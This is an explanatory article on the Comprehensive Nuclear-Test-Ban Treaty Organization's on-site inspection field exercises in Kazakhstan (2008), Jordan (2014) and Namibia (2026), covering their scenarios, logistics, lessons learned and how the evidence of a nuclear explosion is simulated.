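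Walker answered that inspectors might well find nothing in a real inspection. They would still have to identify every suspicious feature, investigate it and decide whether it mattered, so "red herrings" were a fair part of the exercise. He was right that inspectors need to practise on innocent countries, and they had not been able to do so in either scenario at Snezhinsk.

Wang's objection is harder to dismiss for this red herring. A country that is about to test a bomb behaves much like one that has just done so: it guards a borehole, keeps inspectors at a distance and refuses to explain itself. In a real case, the Executive Council would have received a report with many such details but no proof of an explosion. IFE08 ended with the signing of the preliminary findings, so it did not test how the Council's 51 member governments would have judged such a report.

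### What broke down

The most basic equipment, which had little to do with detecting nuclear explosions, caused some of the worst trouble. Impurities in the local diesel repeatedly stopped the modern computer-controlled generators, while sturdier Kazakh models ran without difficulty. The failures cut off the camp's electricity, which the field laboratory and the satellite link to Vienna also needed. The electric toilets, which burned waste, were unreliable as well. The tents did so well that one of the Kazakh hosts asked whether the team would leave some behind.

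Some of the instruments were unfamiliar to their users because member states had donated them just before the exercise. Inspectors also had to combine real measurements with invented ones, and the two did not always fit together. Data flow remained a problem after the exercise. By the summer of 2009 the secretariat was developing a computer system to manage information in the field, but experts who examined it found that none of the seismic group's data passed through it.

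The exercise also showed that inspectors needed a clearer procedure for marking the boundaries of the search area. The players representing Arcania did not know some of their main obligations under the treaty, so the secretariat proposed a list of the practical help that an inspected state might have to provide. A government facing its first inspection at a few days' notice would probably miss some of these obligations too, since even specialists who had prepared for the role did.

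### What the reviewers recommended

At the close of the exercise, CTBTO's *Integrated on-site inspection exercise in Kazakhstan reaches a successful conclusion* declared that the organisation had shown it could carry out an effective inspection. The reviews were more cautious. In December 2008, 79 people, including inspectors, Arcanians, controllers and evaluators, met in Baden, near Vienna, to review the exercise. The evaluators compared their own observations with interviews and surveys, so that no conclusion would rest on a single source. The head of the secretariat's evaluation section, Silvia Alamo, later acknowledged that evaluators needed to be involved earlier, while an exercise was still being designed.

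A later workshop tried to turn the findings into priorities. The *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-16*, which the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California issued, notes that many parts of the inspection system still needed development and that the Commission could not develop them all at once. Its technical priorities were:

- the sampling and analysis of radioactive particles and noble gases
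- visual observation, along with infrared and other multispectral imaging
- active seismic surveys
- a better understanding of the traces that an underground explosion leaves behind

IFE08 had been unable to test several of these properly. The control team had invented the sample results, and nobody had attempted an active seismic survey. Visual observation had produced most of the team's leads, but it is on the list because the inspectors had not known how to interpret them. A better understanding of what a nuclear test leaves behind might have helped.

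The workshop also called for work on health and safety, communications, data flow, the equipment store and the support centre in Vienna. It found that the inspection division's staff lacked some of the necessary expertise, so the Commission would have to hire more people or borrow them from member states. It suggested prioritising the work by comparing each element's importance with how well developed it already was, and then setting measurable milestones.

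The shortage of expertise was partly due to the United States, which had boycotted the Commission's work on inspections since 2001 and withheld its share of the funding. It sent no official representative to Kazakhstan, although some independent American experts went. Johnson (2008) noted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that China, Egypt, Iran and Israel, which had also signed the treaty without ratifying it, all took part in some way. By August 2009 American delegates had rejoined the discussions, and Wang told them and their colleagues that technical work on inspections had clearly declined after the United States left.

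Working Group B could not reach consensus on endorsing the workshop's recommendations. Iran and Brazil objected to the procedure because they did not want a workshop's conclusions to pass straight into official texts. The secretariat had meanwhile drawn up its own action plan for 2009 to 2013, taking into account the evaluation of IFE08. The plan proposed smaller exercises every year and another large one in 2013. Several states supported it, but South Africa and Brazil withheld their support, and some delegations pointed out that the members had never agreed on what "ready" would mean for inspections.

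The Commission also planned to double its pool of surrogate inspectors from 50 to 100 before the next large exercise. According to the American cable, almost none of the government nominees had experience with nuclear matters or inspections. Tóth warned that, with a flat overall budget and no new staff, the Commission would have to think hard about how to support another exercise on the scale of IFE08. In October 2011, Scoop (2011) published the announcement that the member states had approved the budget for a second full exercise. They scheduled it for 2014, a year later than the action plan had proposed.

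## What happened in Jordan in 2014?

The Commission held its second full simulation, the Integrated Field Exercise 2014 (IFE14), beside the Dead Sea from 3 November to 9 December. This time the scenario included a nuclear explosion. The inspectors traced it to an old quarry, where they found radioactive xenon in the soil with about two days of fieldwork left. They had more practice and better instruments than the team in Kazakhstan, but also a cleaner site, because nobody has tested a nuclear weapon in Jordan.

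### Practising the parts first

After IFE08, Working Group B asked the secretariat how it would prepare for another full exercise. According to Sweeney (2013), in *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-20*, the secretariat proposed to rehearse the phases of an inspection separately before putting them together. This became part of its action plan and led to three build-up exercises, all based on one scenario:

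- The first was the launch exercise at Guntramsdorf, in April 2012. The staff had major problems compiling the equipment list, largely because a new inventory database was not fully working.
- In September 2012 more than 90 people practised the arrival and the departure, without the search in between. Over seven working days they moved 65 tonnes of equipment and put up 17 tents, with help from Austrian soldiers. Because they took no measurements, they could not practise writing up findings from real data.
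- The third exercise was for the search itself. The planners scheduled it for 26 May to 7 June 2013, with 12 days of inspection activities.

In the autumn of 2012, 83 people from the secretariat and 19 member states met in Vienna to review the first two exercises. They saw considerable progress in logistics and planning since 2008, but wanted more work on health and safety and on checking equipment at the base. Gordon MacLeod, who was preparing IFE14, said the planners had always concentrated on getting the inspectors ready. The planners had not done the same for the control team or the players representing the inspected state, even though Arcania's players in 2008 had not known some of their main obligations.

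Kimball reports that the Commission also tested individual techniques in Austria, Finland, Hungary and Jordan from 2009. It tried infrared and multispectral sensors for overflights, one of the priorities in the *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-16*, and checked that the inspected state could not eavesdrop on the team's communications.

In Kazakhstan, the inspectors' containers had arrived with broken seals and inaccurate packing lists. For Jordan, the staff put bar codes on all 431 pieces of equipment and used new containers designed for air freight. Inspectors could run sensors and generators straight from these containers without unpacking everything first, according to CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014).

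### Maridia's earthquake

The fullest public account of the exercise is *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015). Mackby was a technical observer at the exercise and had earlier served as secretary of the treaty negotiations, so she knew the rules well but was not a detached critic.

In the scenario, the treaty had been in force for six months when the monitoring network recorded a magnitude 4 seismic event in Maridia, a fictional country in the Middle East, at 5:54 a.m. on 28 October. The network and a station in neighbouring Alluvia then detected xenon-133, a radioactive gas produced by nuclear fission. Alluvia asked for an inspection.

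Maridia had an explanation for both pieces of evidence. It attributed the tremor to an earthquake, since three tectonic plates meet in its region, and produced a map of fault lines. It attributed the xenon to a plant to the southwest that made molybdenum-99 for medical use by splitting uranium, and had been running from 20 to 31 October. Neither explanation was absurd, so the inspectors would have to find something on the ground that an earthquake and a distant plant could not explain.

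Experts from China, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote the scenario. Some participants told Mackby that they found it more plausible than the one Wang Jun had criticised in 2008. Ward Hawkins of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, chaired the task force, which considered 150 locations to find the best place to test 15 inspection techniques. A site chosen to suit that many techniques is likely to make most of them look useful. This approach also conflicted somewhat with MacLeod's aim for the third build-up exercise, where inspectors were supposed to choose instruments because the search required them, not to demonstrate the equipment.

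The simulated Executive Council approved the inspection on 3 November. Fieldwork started on 11 November, two weeks after the event, which is about as late as the treaty's deadlines allow if Alluvia made its request on 2 November, as Kimball's timeline implies. CTBTO's *Integrated Field Exercise 2014 (IFE14)* lists the launch among the phases that the exercise was meant to test, but MacLeod had told the 2012 workshop that the players would not go through the full launch, and Mackby notes that the exercise began after the vote. She also reports that the staff sealed and dispatched all 150 tonnes of equipment within six days. That is much faster than in 2008, when the cargo left Vienna before the fictional tremor occurred, but it did not test how the staff would respond to a surprise request, because the planners had set the exercise for November and December 2014 at least two years earlier.

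### Three times the equipment

Mackby counts 200 scientists and experts from 44 countries, including 40 inspectors and about 25 people playing Maridia's officials. *Use of Geophysical and Remote Sensing Techniques* (Labak, Sussman and colleagues, 2016) reports more than 250 experts from about 50 countries, perhaps because its total includes those who worked on the exercise in Austria. The United States participated fully this time and sent specialists from its national laboratories and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel took part again.

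Kimball's estimate that the exercise cost $10.3 million, including contributions in kind, is probably too low. CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise begins in Jordan* (2014) put the contributions in kind alone at $10 million, which would leave $300,000 for everything else. According to Mackby, the secretariat spent $10 million, and the European Union and ten countries contributed another $10 million in money and in kind. On Mackby's figures, the exercise cost about $20 million, about half of it donated.

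The inspectors used 15 of the 17 techniques that the Commission counts in the treaty, leaving out drilling and resonance seismometry. Four research fellows, writing in a collection published by the CTBTO (2026), explain that drilling was too expensive, citing a 2017 article by Edward Ifft. They do not regard its omission as a drawback because drilling is a last resort. But inspectors would drill when their other evidence was strong and a state still denied everything, as Maridia did to the end. Neither the fellows nor Mackby gives a reason for omitting resonance seismometry.

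The fellows count only eight techniques for 2008, which makes the progress look greater than it was. Their list omits electrical conductivity measurements and argon-37, although inspectors in Kazakhstan worked with both. Adding them gives ten, the number Mackby uses. The most important additions in 2014 were multispectral imaging, measurements of radioactive xenon, active seismic surveys and gravity mapping.

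The two exercises differed in more than size:

| | Kazakhstan, 2008 | Jordan, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| What had happened | An earthquake, near a site where the state was preparing a test | A nuclear explosion |
| Inspection area | Former test site with old craters, boreholes and contamination | Dead Sea shore, canyons and mountains, with no history of testing |
| Base | Tents on the steppe, more than a day's journey from Almaty | Work tents in a car park, with beds in a nearby hotel |
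| Equipment | 50 tonnes | 150 tonnes |
| Fieldwork | 17 days | About 23 days |
| Techniques | 8 or 10, depending on the count | 15 |
| American government | Absent | Full participant |

The planners again shortened the treaty's timetable, cutting the initial period to ten days of fieldwork and allowing 13 more for the more intrusive techniques. Participants worked 12 to 14 hours a day.

### Twenty-nine places to look

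Team leader Gregor Malich and his colleagues used satellite images and archive material to plan their first activities. One group then flew over the whole 1,000 square kilometres in helicopters with hand-held cameras. They looked for fresh landslides, scraped earth and new roads, especially roads that led nowhere.

Other inspectors set up 18 seismic stations to detect aftershocks. *The Seismic Aftershock Monitoring System (SAMS) for OSI* (Gestermann, Sick and colleagues, 2016) describes each station as a small array of four sensors, about 100 metres across. One aim was to record events down to magnitude −2.0. Each step on the magnitude scale means a tenfold change in ground motion, so such tremors would move the ground a million times less than the one that had triggered the inspection. The inspection area ranged from about 420 metres below sea level to 1,850 metres above it, and Gestermann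 and colleagues write that this terrain caused considerable problems, which they had not expected after the build-up exercises in Austria and Hungary.

By the end of the initial period, the network had detected four local events. The inspectors identified one as an explosion and at least one other as a possible aftershock. This was more evidence than the team in Kazakhstan had found for either side's story, but it was inconclusive because an aftershock can follow an earthquake as well as a bomb.

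The inspectors outlined each suspicious area on their maps and called it a polygon. By 20 November they had 29 polygons and had carried out 137 field missions, including sampling and laboratory work. Of those missions, 35 were for visual observation on the ground. Kimball's summary of the scenario, based on a briefing on 15 November, instead describes the team quickly narrowing its search to four areas.

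On 22 November the team reported "a discrepancy" between Maridia's explanation and its own findings, and said it had not finished collecting facts. Another overflight, more ground missions and new data on the epicentre from the International Data Centre then allowed the inspectors to drop most of the polygons in the south or move them down their list. The new data may have been part of the script. Two members of the control team contributed to a conference poster, *Operations Support Centre and International Data Centre Interactions during IFE14*, which refers to material that the control team and the data centre supplied during the exercise.

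Two places had stood out within the first ten days. At polygon 18, a short dirt road ended at a locked, grated door in a hillside, beside some newly laid stones. The inspectors suspected a tunnel. They drew air from behind the door through a tube, and later returned to mark out the slope above it and measure gravity there, because a hollow space would slightly weaken the pull. A quarrel broke out during the work when an inspector touched a pipe without permission and its cap came off.

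Polygon 29 was an old quarry. A pipe with wires in it stuck out of the ground, nearby buildings had cracks, and someone had recently ploughed the land next to the site. Satellite pictures showed that the road to it had been in better condition since September. An earthquake could have cracked the buildings, and a quarry could need a good road for many reasons, but together the clues were enough to justify a closer look. Maridia responded by restricting access to the area.

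The 2014 inspectors narrowed their search much further than the 2008 team, who had named three priority areas and refused to rule out the rest. Both teams had about the same time in the field before their progress reports were due, but differences between the sites make the comparison less fair. Wang's team in 2008 had to look for one recent explosion among the remains of old Soviet ones, whereas Malich's team in 2014 could treat a wired pipe or unusual radioactivity as suspicious from the start. Better preparation probably helped, but it is impossible to tell from the two exercises how much of the improvement was due to the site.

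### Xenon under the quarry

The inspectors wanted to sample gas from below the surface at both places, using large machines that make holes up to about five metres deep. Maridia delayed the machines for a few days, and they arrived around 25 November. At the quarry, inspectors put tubes into the holes and drew air into a large yellow balloon overnight. They then compressed the gas into a tank like a scuba diver's and took it to a portable laboratory at the base. One of the Maridians kept telling the inspectors that they would find nothing and that Maridia was innocent.

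By 2 December, two days before fieldwork was due to end, the laboratory had found xenon in several samples from the quarry. The team eventually reported xenon-133, xenon-131m and argon-37. An expert told Mackby that the levels could count as "strong evidence of a nuclear explosion".

The xenon was the decisive evidence. Mackby notes that high levels of argon-37 might be expected in a limestone quarry anyway, because limestone is rich in calcium. Inspectors also found iodine-131, another product of fission, but Maridia said it came from a spill during a groundwater study. But Charles Carrigan, an American physicist playing one of the Maridians, acknowledged that his side would struggle to attribute the xenon to anything but an underground nuclear explosion. Maridia's story about the medical isotope plant could explain xenon drifting past a monitoring station, but it could not easily account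 for several detections in the soil under one quarry.

The late date would have mattered in a real inspection because xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.24 days. By 2 December, 35 days after the event, only about one per cent of the original amount would have remained. Half of the argon-37, which has a half-life of 35 days, would have remained. In the exercise, the control team added radioactive gas to some of the samples before the laboratory analysed them. The inspectors therefore showed that they could choose the right quarry, handle the samples and recognise the gases, but they did not show that enough xenon would have remained to detect.

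Malich said that the team also used geophysical methods at the site and found signs consistent with a recent underground nuclear explosion. Labak and colleagues write that the scenario's designers had planted shallow targets, such as pipes and borehole casings, for these methods to detect. Kazakhstan had been a better test of the methods, because the instruments there responded to changes that real nuclear explosions had made underground.

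On 6 December both sides signed the preliminary findings, though Maridia still denied all the allegations. It was not the inspectors' role to give a verdict, but experts at the exercise privately agreed that the findings pointed to a nuclear explosion in polygon 29.

### What took too long

The experts Mackby spoke to thought highly of the exercise overall, but they thought the inspectors should have found the iodine-131 sooner. The isotope has a half-life of about eight days, and its presence was a good reason to concentrate on the quarry, even if Maridia had an excuse for it. Some inspectors had also missed obvious clues. The experts said the team should have taken more samples and studied its existing data more carefully before going out, because some of the places it considered could not have been nuclear test sites.

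More samples would have meant more laboratory work. The teams analysed only three to five a day, and inspectors had to split each sample, give half to Maridia and put bar codes on both halves. The experts did not say whether the laboratory could have handled more.

The terrain and negotiations with local people also caused delays. The inspectors underestimated how long it would take to reach places in the mountains, where they travelled in convoys of five cars. They needed private landowners' consent to install instruments or carry out gamma surveys, and they also had to bargain with Bedouin herders. A flock of sheep blocking the road held up one group on its way to the quarry. Even when a treaty obliges a government to admit inspectors, they still have to deal with the people who live there. The research fellows add that the need for permission left equipment unattended, which was a security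 risk.

Rodents chewed through cables almost every day, which destroyed some of the data. A high-resolution camera failed on the first overflight, some radiation detectors broke down, and faults in other equipment delayed later flights. The experts thought the staff should have run and tested the instruments more often during storage in Vienna. In 2012, the reviewers had already asked for better equipment checks, though mainly at the base.

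The new containers may well have helped with the logistical problems of 2008, but the fellows overstate the case when they say the containers resolved them. The secretariat's camp in Kazakhstan was remote and depended on its own generators and toilets, whereas the participants in Jordan slept in a hotel, so IFE14 did not show that the Commission could now run a camp like the first one without trouble. Communications worked well, with five systems, including satellite links, reaching nearly the whole inspection area. A light, portable antenna provided the main connection to the support centre in Austria, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2014* (2015).

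Inspectors could send data from a canyon to the base, but people there had trouble keeping up with it. The leader of the Maridian side found the flow of information hard to follow and wanted it streamlined, according to the fellows. Peter Sankey, a British scientist who helped write the scenario, also said the teams needed to upload and process information faster. They often analysed data only after they had finished collecting it, instead of using it as it came in to decide where to go next. Data flow had already been a problem in Kazakhstan, and it remained one after six years and three build-up exercises. The leader of the control team thought more build-up exercises would have helped.

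### "On its own terms"

John Walker, who had led Arcania's side in 2008, headed the evaluation team in Jordan. His preliminary verdict was that "on its own terms, the exercise has been successful", and he saw clear improvements over IFE08 and the three build-up exercises.

Walker had helped to set those terms. At the 2012 workshop he and a colleague named Oliver presented a plan for judging the exercise, two years before it took place. That was an improvement on 2008, when the evaluators had joined too late to influence the design. They proposed four main questions:

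- How much progress had the Commission made?
- How well prepared was it now?
- Which capabilities and training did it still lack?
- How useful were the exercises as a way of testing inspections?

Walker pointed out that the evaluators would first have to define words such as "timely" and "effective", and outlined a possible scoring system. Such definitions could have helped with an old complaint that the members had never agreed on what "ready" meant.

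The Commission's leaders were much less careful. On 18 November, two weeks before the laboratory detected xenon at the quarry, Executive Secretary Lassina Zerbo said that the exercise, together with the detection of North Korea's tests, proved the organisation was ready to detect any type of nuclear explosion. When the exercise ended, he said it was "absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from us". One successful search, at a site the organisers had prepared and with gas they had supplied, cannot support such a claim. MacLeod, the CTBTO manager in charge of the exercise, described its main goal more modestly as finding out what needed fixing and what did not.

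The Commission planned a longer review for 2015, with workshops in Israel in the spring and Vienna in June. Participants would discuss the equipment, procedures and management, as well as the external evaluators' observations. The secretariat would submit a new action plan to the member states by the end of the year. A further programme of exercises covered 2016 to 2020. As part of it, the Commission held a table-top exercise from 6 to 10 November 2017, which CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Table-Top Exercise* describes as a test of procedures revised in light of IFE14. The exercise focused on how the inspection team and its field groups should function.

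## What did Namibia add in 2026, after twelve years without a full exercise?

The Commission followed the table-top exercise of 2017 with a build-up exercise in Austria in 2019, but it did not stage another full simulation until the Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26). IFE26 ran from 10 October to 20 November 2026 in the Erongo Region of Namibia, a coastal desert with naturally uranium-rich soil. The inspectors apparently relied less on borrowed instruments than the team in Jordan. Data handling had caused trouble in both earlier exercises, and the inspectors had new tools for it. It is too early to say how well these changes worked, because by late November 2026 neither the CTBTO nor the press appears to have published the outcome of the scenario or an evaluation.

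### The host that dropped out

The Commission originally planned the exercise for 2025. Namibia had offered in 2022 to host one, but the Commission approved Sri Lanka, whose government announced the plan in 2023, according to Newsfirst's *SL's Commitment to Nuclear Non-Proliferation*. Sri Lanka still seemed committed on 2 January 2025, when its deputy defence minister chaired a preparatory meeting. Its Ministry of Defence, in *Sri Lanka to Host Prominent International Nuclear-Test-Ban Exercise* (2025), predicted hundreds of foreign delegates and more than 10 million euros in revenue.

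In February, Sri Lanka told Working Group B that it could not host the exercise after all. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) does not explain why. The secretariat reconsidered Namibia's offer and concluded that the proposed area and facilities were still suitable. The member states agreed in May to open negotiations, a small delegation visited Namibia in June, and the Namibian government confirmed in November that it would host.

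The change of host delayed the exercise by about a year. The delay would probably have been longer if the Commission had not had a three-year-old offer to return to. It would have had to find another government willing to lend up to 1,000 square kilometres of varied ground, and then check whether the site suited an inspection.

### Practice in the Hungarian hills

The last large rehearsal was a three-week build-up exercise in the summer of 2024, when the Commission still expected to go to Sri Lanka. It was held near Gyöngyös, Hungary, about 80 kilometres from Budapest, with more than 130 participants from 42 countries (CTBTO, 2024). It was the fifth build-up exercise and the first in five years. The inspection team had its full 40 members and nearly 100 tonnes of equipment, but it searched only 382 square kilometres. Each inspector therefore had about 10 square kilometres to cover, compared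 with 25 in an inspection area of the maximum size, which made the exercise a much easier test of whether a team can search its whole area.

That autumn, 76 experts from 41 states met in Vienna to review the exercise, along with the smaller directed exercises of 2023. The secretariat then worked on the power supply, a weak point since Kazakhstan, and acquired two generator sets for the base. It also bought five "flight pods", which let it send more of its equipment by cargo aircraft.

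### Real uranium, invented evidence

About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in Namibia, Floyd told Chernenko. *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, a conference poster by Summers and Bramnik, two of the secretariat's planners, put the point of entry at the port of Walvis Bay and the base in the seaside town of Swakopmund. A support centre in Vienna and the Commission's test centre at Seibersdorf, also in Austria, would assist remotely. The equipment weighed about 150 tonnes, as much as in Jordan, and travelled by sea and air, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026).

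Hartman (2026) reported in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* that by 16 October the teams had begun searching about 900 square kilometres for planted sites. The 150 million Namibian dollars in his headline are worth between 8 and 10 million US dollars at the exchange rates of recent years. That is about half of Mackby's figure for the exercise in Jordan, but hers includes donated equipment and the Namibian figure may not.

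The search area stretched from the Khan River to the Rössing uranium mine and the nearby Valencia project, according to Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026). Uranium and its decay products give off gamma radiation, so a high reading there is little evidence of a nuclear explosion by itself. Inspectors have to measure the gamma rays' energies to tell ordinary rock from the caesium or iodine that an explosion leaves behind. Mining also produces fresh roads and scraped earth, both of which the team in Jordan had treated as possible clues. Erongo's misleading signs make it more like the old test site in Kazakhstan than the Dead Sea shore, so if the inspectors did find the right place, it would be harder to attribute their success to an easy site.

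The evidence was artificial. Floyd said an international group of experts had written the scenario and placed physical evidence and other objects in the landscape, without using any nuclear material. According to Namib Times, the organisers would use artificially generated data and no radiation or explosives. The instruments could therefore detect real uranium, but any radioactive trace of a bomb had to come from the control team's data.

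In Jordan, landowners and herders had delayed some of the fieldwork. Before the Namibian exercise, a committee from several of the country's ministries visited Walvis Bay, Swakopmund and Arandis to explain it to residents. These visits may well have prevented some disputes between residents and inspectors. In a real inspection, a government would have only days to inform residents.

### What the planners wanted to test

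IFE26 was partly a test of new capabilities and partly a check that the old ones still existed. Summers and Bramnik list both among its objectives: to evaluate progress since 2015, and to ensure that the Commission had maintained what it could already do. They also compare the techniques available for each exercise. The main changes since Jordan are these:

| Technique | Jordan, 2014 | Available for Namibia, 2026 |
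|---|---|---|
| Infrared and multispectral imaging | Partly used, with member states' support | Fully |
| Radioactive xenon measurements | Used, with member states' support | Fully |
| Argon-37 measurements | Used, with member states' support | Only at a laboratory off site |
| Passive seismic monitoring | Fully used | Fully, with stations that can transmit their data |
| Active seismic surveys | Partly used, with member states' support | Fully, with a hired source of vibrations |
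| Resonance seismometry | Not used | Partly: inspectors can record data but not process them |
| Drilling | Not used | As a concept only |

Summers and Bramnik made this comparison before the exercise, so it does not show what the inspectors used in Namibia. Some of the entries for 2014 also look more like plans than results. For example, the comparison lists a full set of 50 seismic stations for that year's team, but Gestermann and colleagues describe a network of 18.

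The main improvement is that the Commission seems to need less help from its members, though it still needs some. Canada agreed to supply two gamma imagers, which detect radiation from all directions, and to help pay for shipping equipment to and from Namibia. The Commission also planned to hire the airborne equipment for magnetic mapping.

The Commission had less capacity to measure argon-37 in the field than it did in 2014. It signed a contract for a prototype detector in late 2024, but the contractor was still designing it at the end of 2025. Samples from Namibia would therefore have to go to a laboratory elsewhere. The delay is a more serious problem than decay. A sample loses only about 13 per cent of its argon-37 in a week, but inspectors can't use argon-37 to decide where to look, as they did at Snezhinsk, until they have the result.

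To prepare for Namibia, experts tried resonance seismometry in a cave area in western Slovakia in October 2025. They also used a fibre-optic cable as a long line of vibration sensors, a first for inspection work, with substantial technical support from China.

The secretariat had put a lot of work into the flow of data. Seismic stations can transmit their recordings, so inspectors don't have to drive out and collect them. Up to four inspectors on an overflight can now record what they see at the same time, and each entry is tied to a location. A mapping system called GIMO links the team's questions about a place to the missions that might answer them, and then to the findings. It could help prevent the late analysis seen in Jordan. One of the most useful things the evaluation could reveal is whether GIMO kept up with a search of 900 square kilometres.

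IFE26 did not test speed, though. Shipping cargo from Europe to Namibia by sea takes weeks, far longer than the six days the treaty allows. The flight pods should help, but in a real inspection the secretariat would also have to find enough aircraft at short notice.

### Russian experts in Swakopmund

Chernenko asked Floyd whether Russian experts were taking part. "Yes, of course!" he replied, but he did not say how many there were or what roles they played. In Summers and Bramnik's provisional breakdown, 7 per cent of the participants, or about 17 people, came from Eastern Europe, the treaty region that includes Russia. Another 25 per cent came from North America and Western Europe, and nearly a third were the secretariat's own staff.

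The Russians came while both Washington and Moscow were talking about the conditions under which they might test again. Floyd told Chernenko that if any major nuclear power resumed testing, other countries would probably follow, including some that had never tested. He called this a "domino effect" that could get out of control.

The Russians' presence is weak evidence of their government's intentions, because sending a few experts is easy and commits it to nothing. But it lets specialists from a country that has revoked its ratification learn the procedures and point out what they dislike about them. It also makes the exercise more realistic, because in a real inspection the Director-General would have to build a team from countries that distrust one another.

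The Commission met on 25 November, five days after the exercise ended. At the meeting, the Iranian ambassador, Reza Najafi, condemned American and Israeli attacks on his country's nuclear facilities and said they could further delay the treaty's entry into force, according to ABNA's *Diamnya institusi antarabangsa tentang pencerobohan terhadap Iran mempersoalkan kredibiliti mereka* (2026).

An evaluation would have been early anyway, since the Commission allowed a year for the full review of the exercise in Jordan. External evaluators went to Namibia, and the secretariat's programme for 2026 and 2027 includes a review of IFE26, so a detailed account may not appear before 2027. Outsiders do not yet know whether the fictional state had carried out a nuclear test.

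### Keeping a part-time inspectorate ready

Oleg Rozhkov, who heads the inspection division, told Africanews that IFE26 was only the third full exercise in the organisation's 30 years. Twelve years had passed since the exercise in Jordan, a long gap for a system with no permanent inspectors. The people on its roster are national experts with other jobs, who may retire, move to different work or forget what they learned.

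The Commission has kept recruiting. In 2025 it had 140 people on its roster from three training cycles and another 96 in training. Together they came from 74 states. In the launch exercise of 2012, only a third of the people whom the staff contacted were available. At that rate, a roster of 140 would yield about 47 inspectors for a team of 40. The Director-General would then have to exclude nationals of the accusing and accused states, and the rest might not include enough seismologists and radiation specialists.

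Those on the roster also have to keep up their knowledge. In late 2025 the secretariat marked all of them "pending refresher" until they passed two timed remote tests. Passing shows that they remember what they were taught, but it is much weaker evidence that they can still set up a seismic station in a desert wind.

Practical training reaches fewer people. In 2025, 45 experts from 21 states practised with inspection equipment at Seibersdorf, in eight groups. Another 23 took a course on managing data, in which they planned missions, allocated resources and drafted reports. Thirteen trainees practised writing the reports that the treaty requires from team leaders. The team leaders chosen for Namibia, and their deputies, had a separate programme in London.

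It is debatable how far such courses can replace a full exercise. The head of the organisation told the 2024 workshop that only large field exercises can validate the separate parts of an inspection, according to CTBTO's *Lessons learned to action*. He has an interest in saying so, since he needs member states to pay for them. But the research fellows who compared the exercises in Kazakhstan and Jordan also consider regular, realistic exercises essential, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper*.

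The experience in Jordan mostly supports them, since the trouble with data persisted there despite three build-up exercises. A physicist can probably stay competent with a gravity meter by using one at home or on a week's course. But nobody can practise alone what a real inspection would also require, which is working in a team of 40, most of whom have never worked together, and deciding each evening where to send everyone the next morning.

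Long gaps between exercises also harm equipment, as the breakdowns in Jordan suggested, and member states may not be able to lend the same instruments again twelve years later. Replacing instruments and holding full exercises more often would both cost money. In late 2025 the member states adopted a budget for 2026 and 2027 with no increase, not even for inflation. The secretariat's programme for those two years includes drawing up a longer-term plan to have inspections ready when the treaty enters into force.

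## How is the evidence of a nuclear explosion simulated?

Malcolm Coxhead, who took part in the exercise in Kazakhstan, told Arms Control Today that it is hard to simulate a nuclear explosion when "we can't let one off for real". The organisers have to work out what a bomb would have left behind, then supply as much of it as safety, money and the host government allow. The inspectors in Kazakhstan, Jordan and Namibia therefore faced a mix of real features of the landscape, objects the organisers had planted, and measurements they had made up.

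### What an underground explosion leaves behind

An underground nuclear explosion opens a cavity and cracks the rock around it. The roof of the cavity may later fall in, leaving a column of rubble called a chimney. The ground produces aftershocks as it settles. Inspectors try to record them early because their number falls rapidly, according to CTBTO.

The cavity and the rubble last much longer. Gravity measurements can reveal the cavity, and broken rock carries vibrations and electric currents differently from solid rock. Arndt and colleagues also list changes in the groundwater and the buried remains of equipment the testers installed. The testers also have to dig the hole, lower the bomb and run cables to it, which leaves roads, scraped earth and pipes. But mines and quarries leave most of these traces too.

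Radioactivity is much more specific evidence, because a nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium into lighter elements, including iodine, caesium and xenon. Most of the solid particles stay underground unless the explosion vents. Burnett and Milbrath (2016), in *Radionuclide Observables for the Platte Underground Nuclear Test on 14 April 1962*, studied an American test that released an estimated 0.36 per cent of its radioactivity. The fallout drifted north, and some patches of ground received a hundred times as much as others. They calculated what inspectors would have detected between one week and two years later. Over that time, decay would have removed 99.7 per cent of the activity of the 17 radioactive substances relevant to an inspection, leaving them detectable only on the ground closest to the explosion.

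Gases can escape even when the particles do not. A drop in air pressure draws gas up through cracks in the rock, which can move it orders of magnitude more effectively than diffusion (Annewandter and Kalinowski, 2007, *Migration of Noble Gas Tracer of Underground Nuclear Testing*). Whether inspectors find anything at the surface therefore depends partly on the weather and the local geology.

*Noble Gas Migration Experiment to Support Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Verification* (2015) describes a test in Nevada of whether gas from an underground nuclear explosion would reach the surface. Researchers pumped argon-37, xenon-127 and 121 kilograms of a non-radioactive tracer gas into the cavity left by an old nuclear test. They later detected the gases in soil samples, using methods that inspectors might use. None of the field exercises has included such a test.

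### How calcium turns into argon

Argon-37 does not come from the bomb's fuel. A calcium-40 nucleus in the surrounding rock has 20 protons and 20 neutrons. When a fast neutron from the explosion hits it, the nucleus can absorb the neutron and throw out an alpha particle, which consists of two protons and two neutrons. That leaves 18 protons and 19 neutrons, which is argon-37:

n + ⁴⁰Ca → ³⁷Ar + α

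Calcium is common in rock, so a nuclear explosion makes argon-37 in most places where a state might carry out a test. The gas also barely reacts with anything as it rises to the surface.

Small amounts of argon-37 occur naturally, although Arms Control Today wrote in 2008 that it does not. Cosmic rays produce neutrons that cause the same reaction in the soil. Purtschert (2015), in *Ar-37 in Atmospheric and Sub-Soil Gases*, reported air measurements from around the world of about 1 to 5 millibecquerels per cubic metre. At 5 millibecquerels, one argon-37 atom decays every 200 seconds in a cubic metre of air. Air descending from the stratosphere may raise the level to 8 or 10 millibecquerels.

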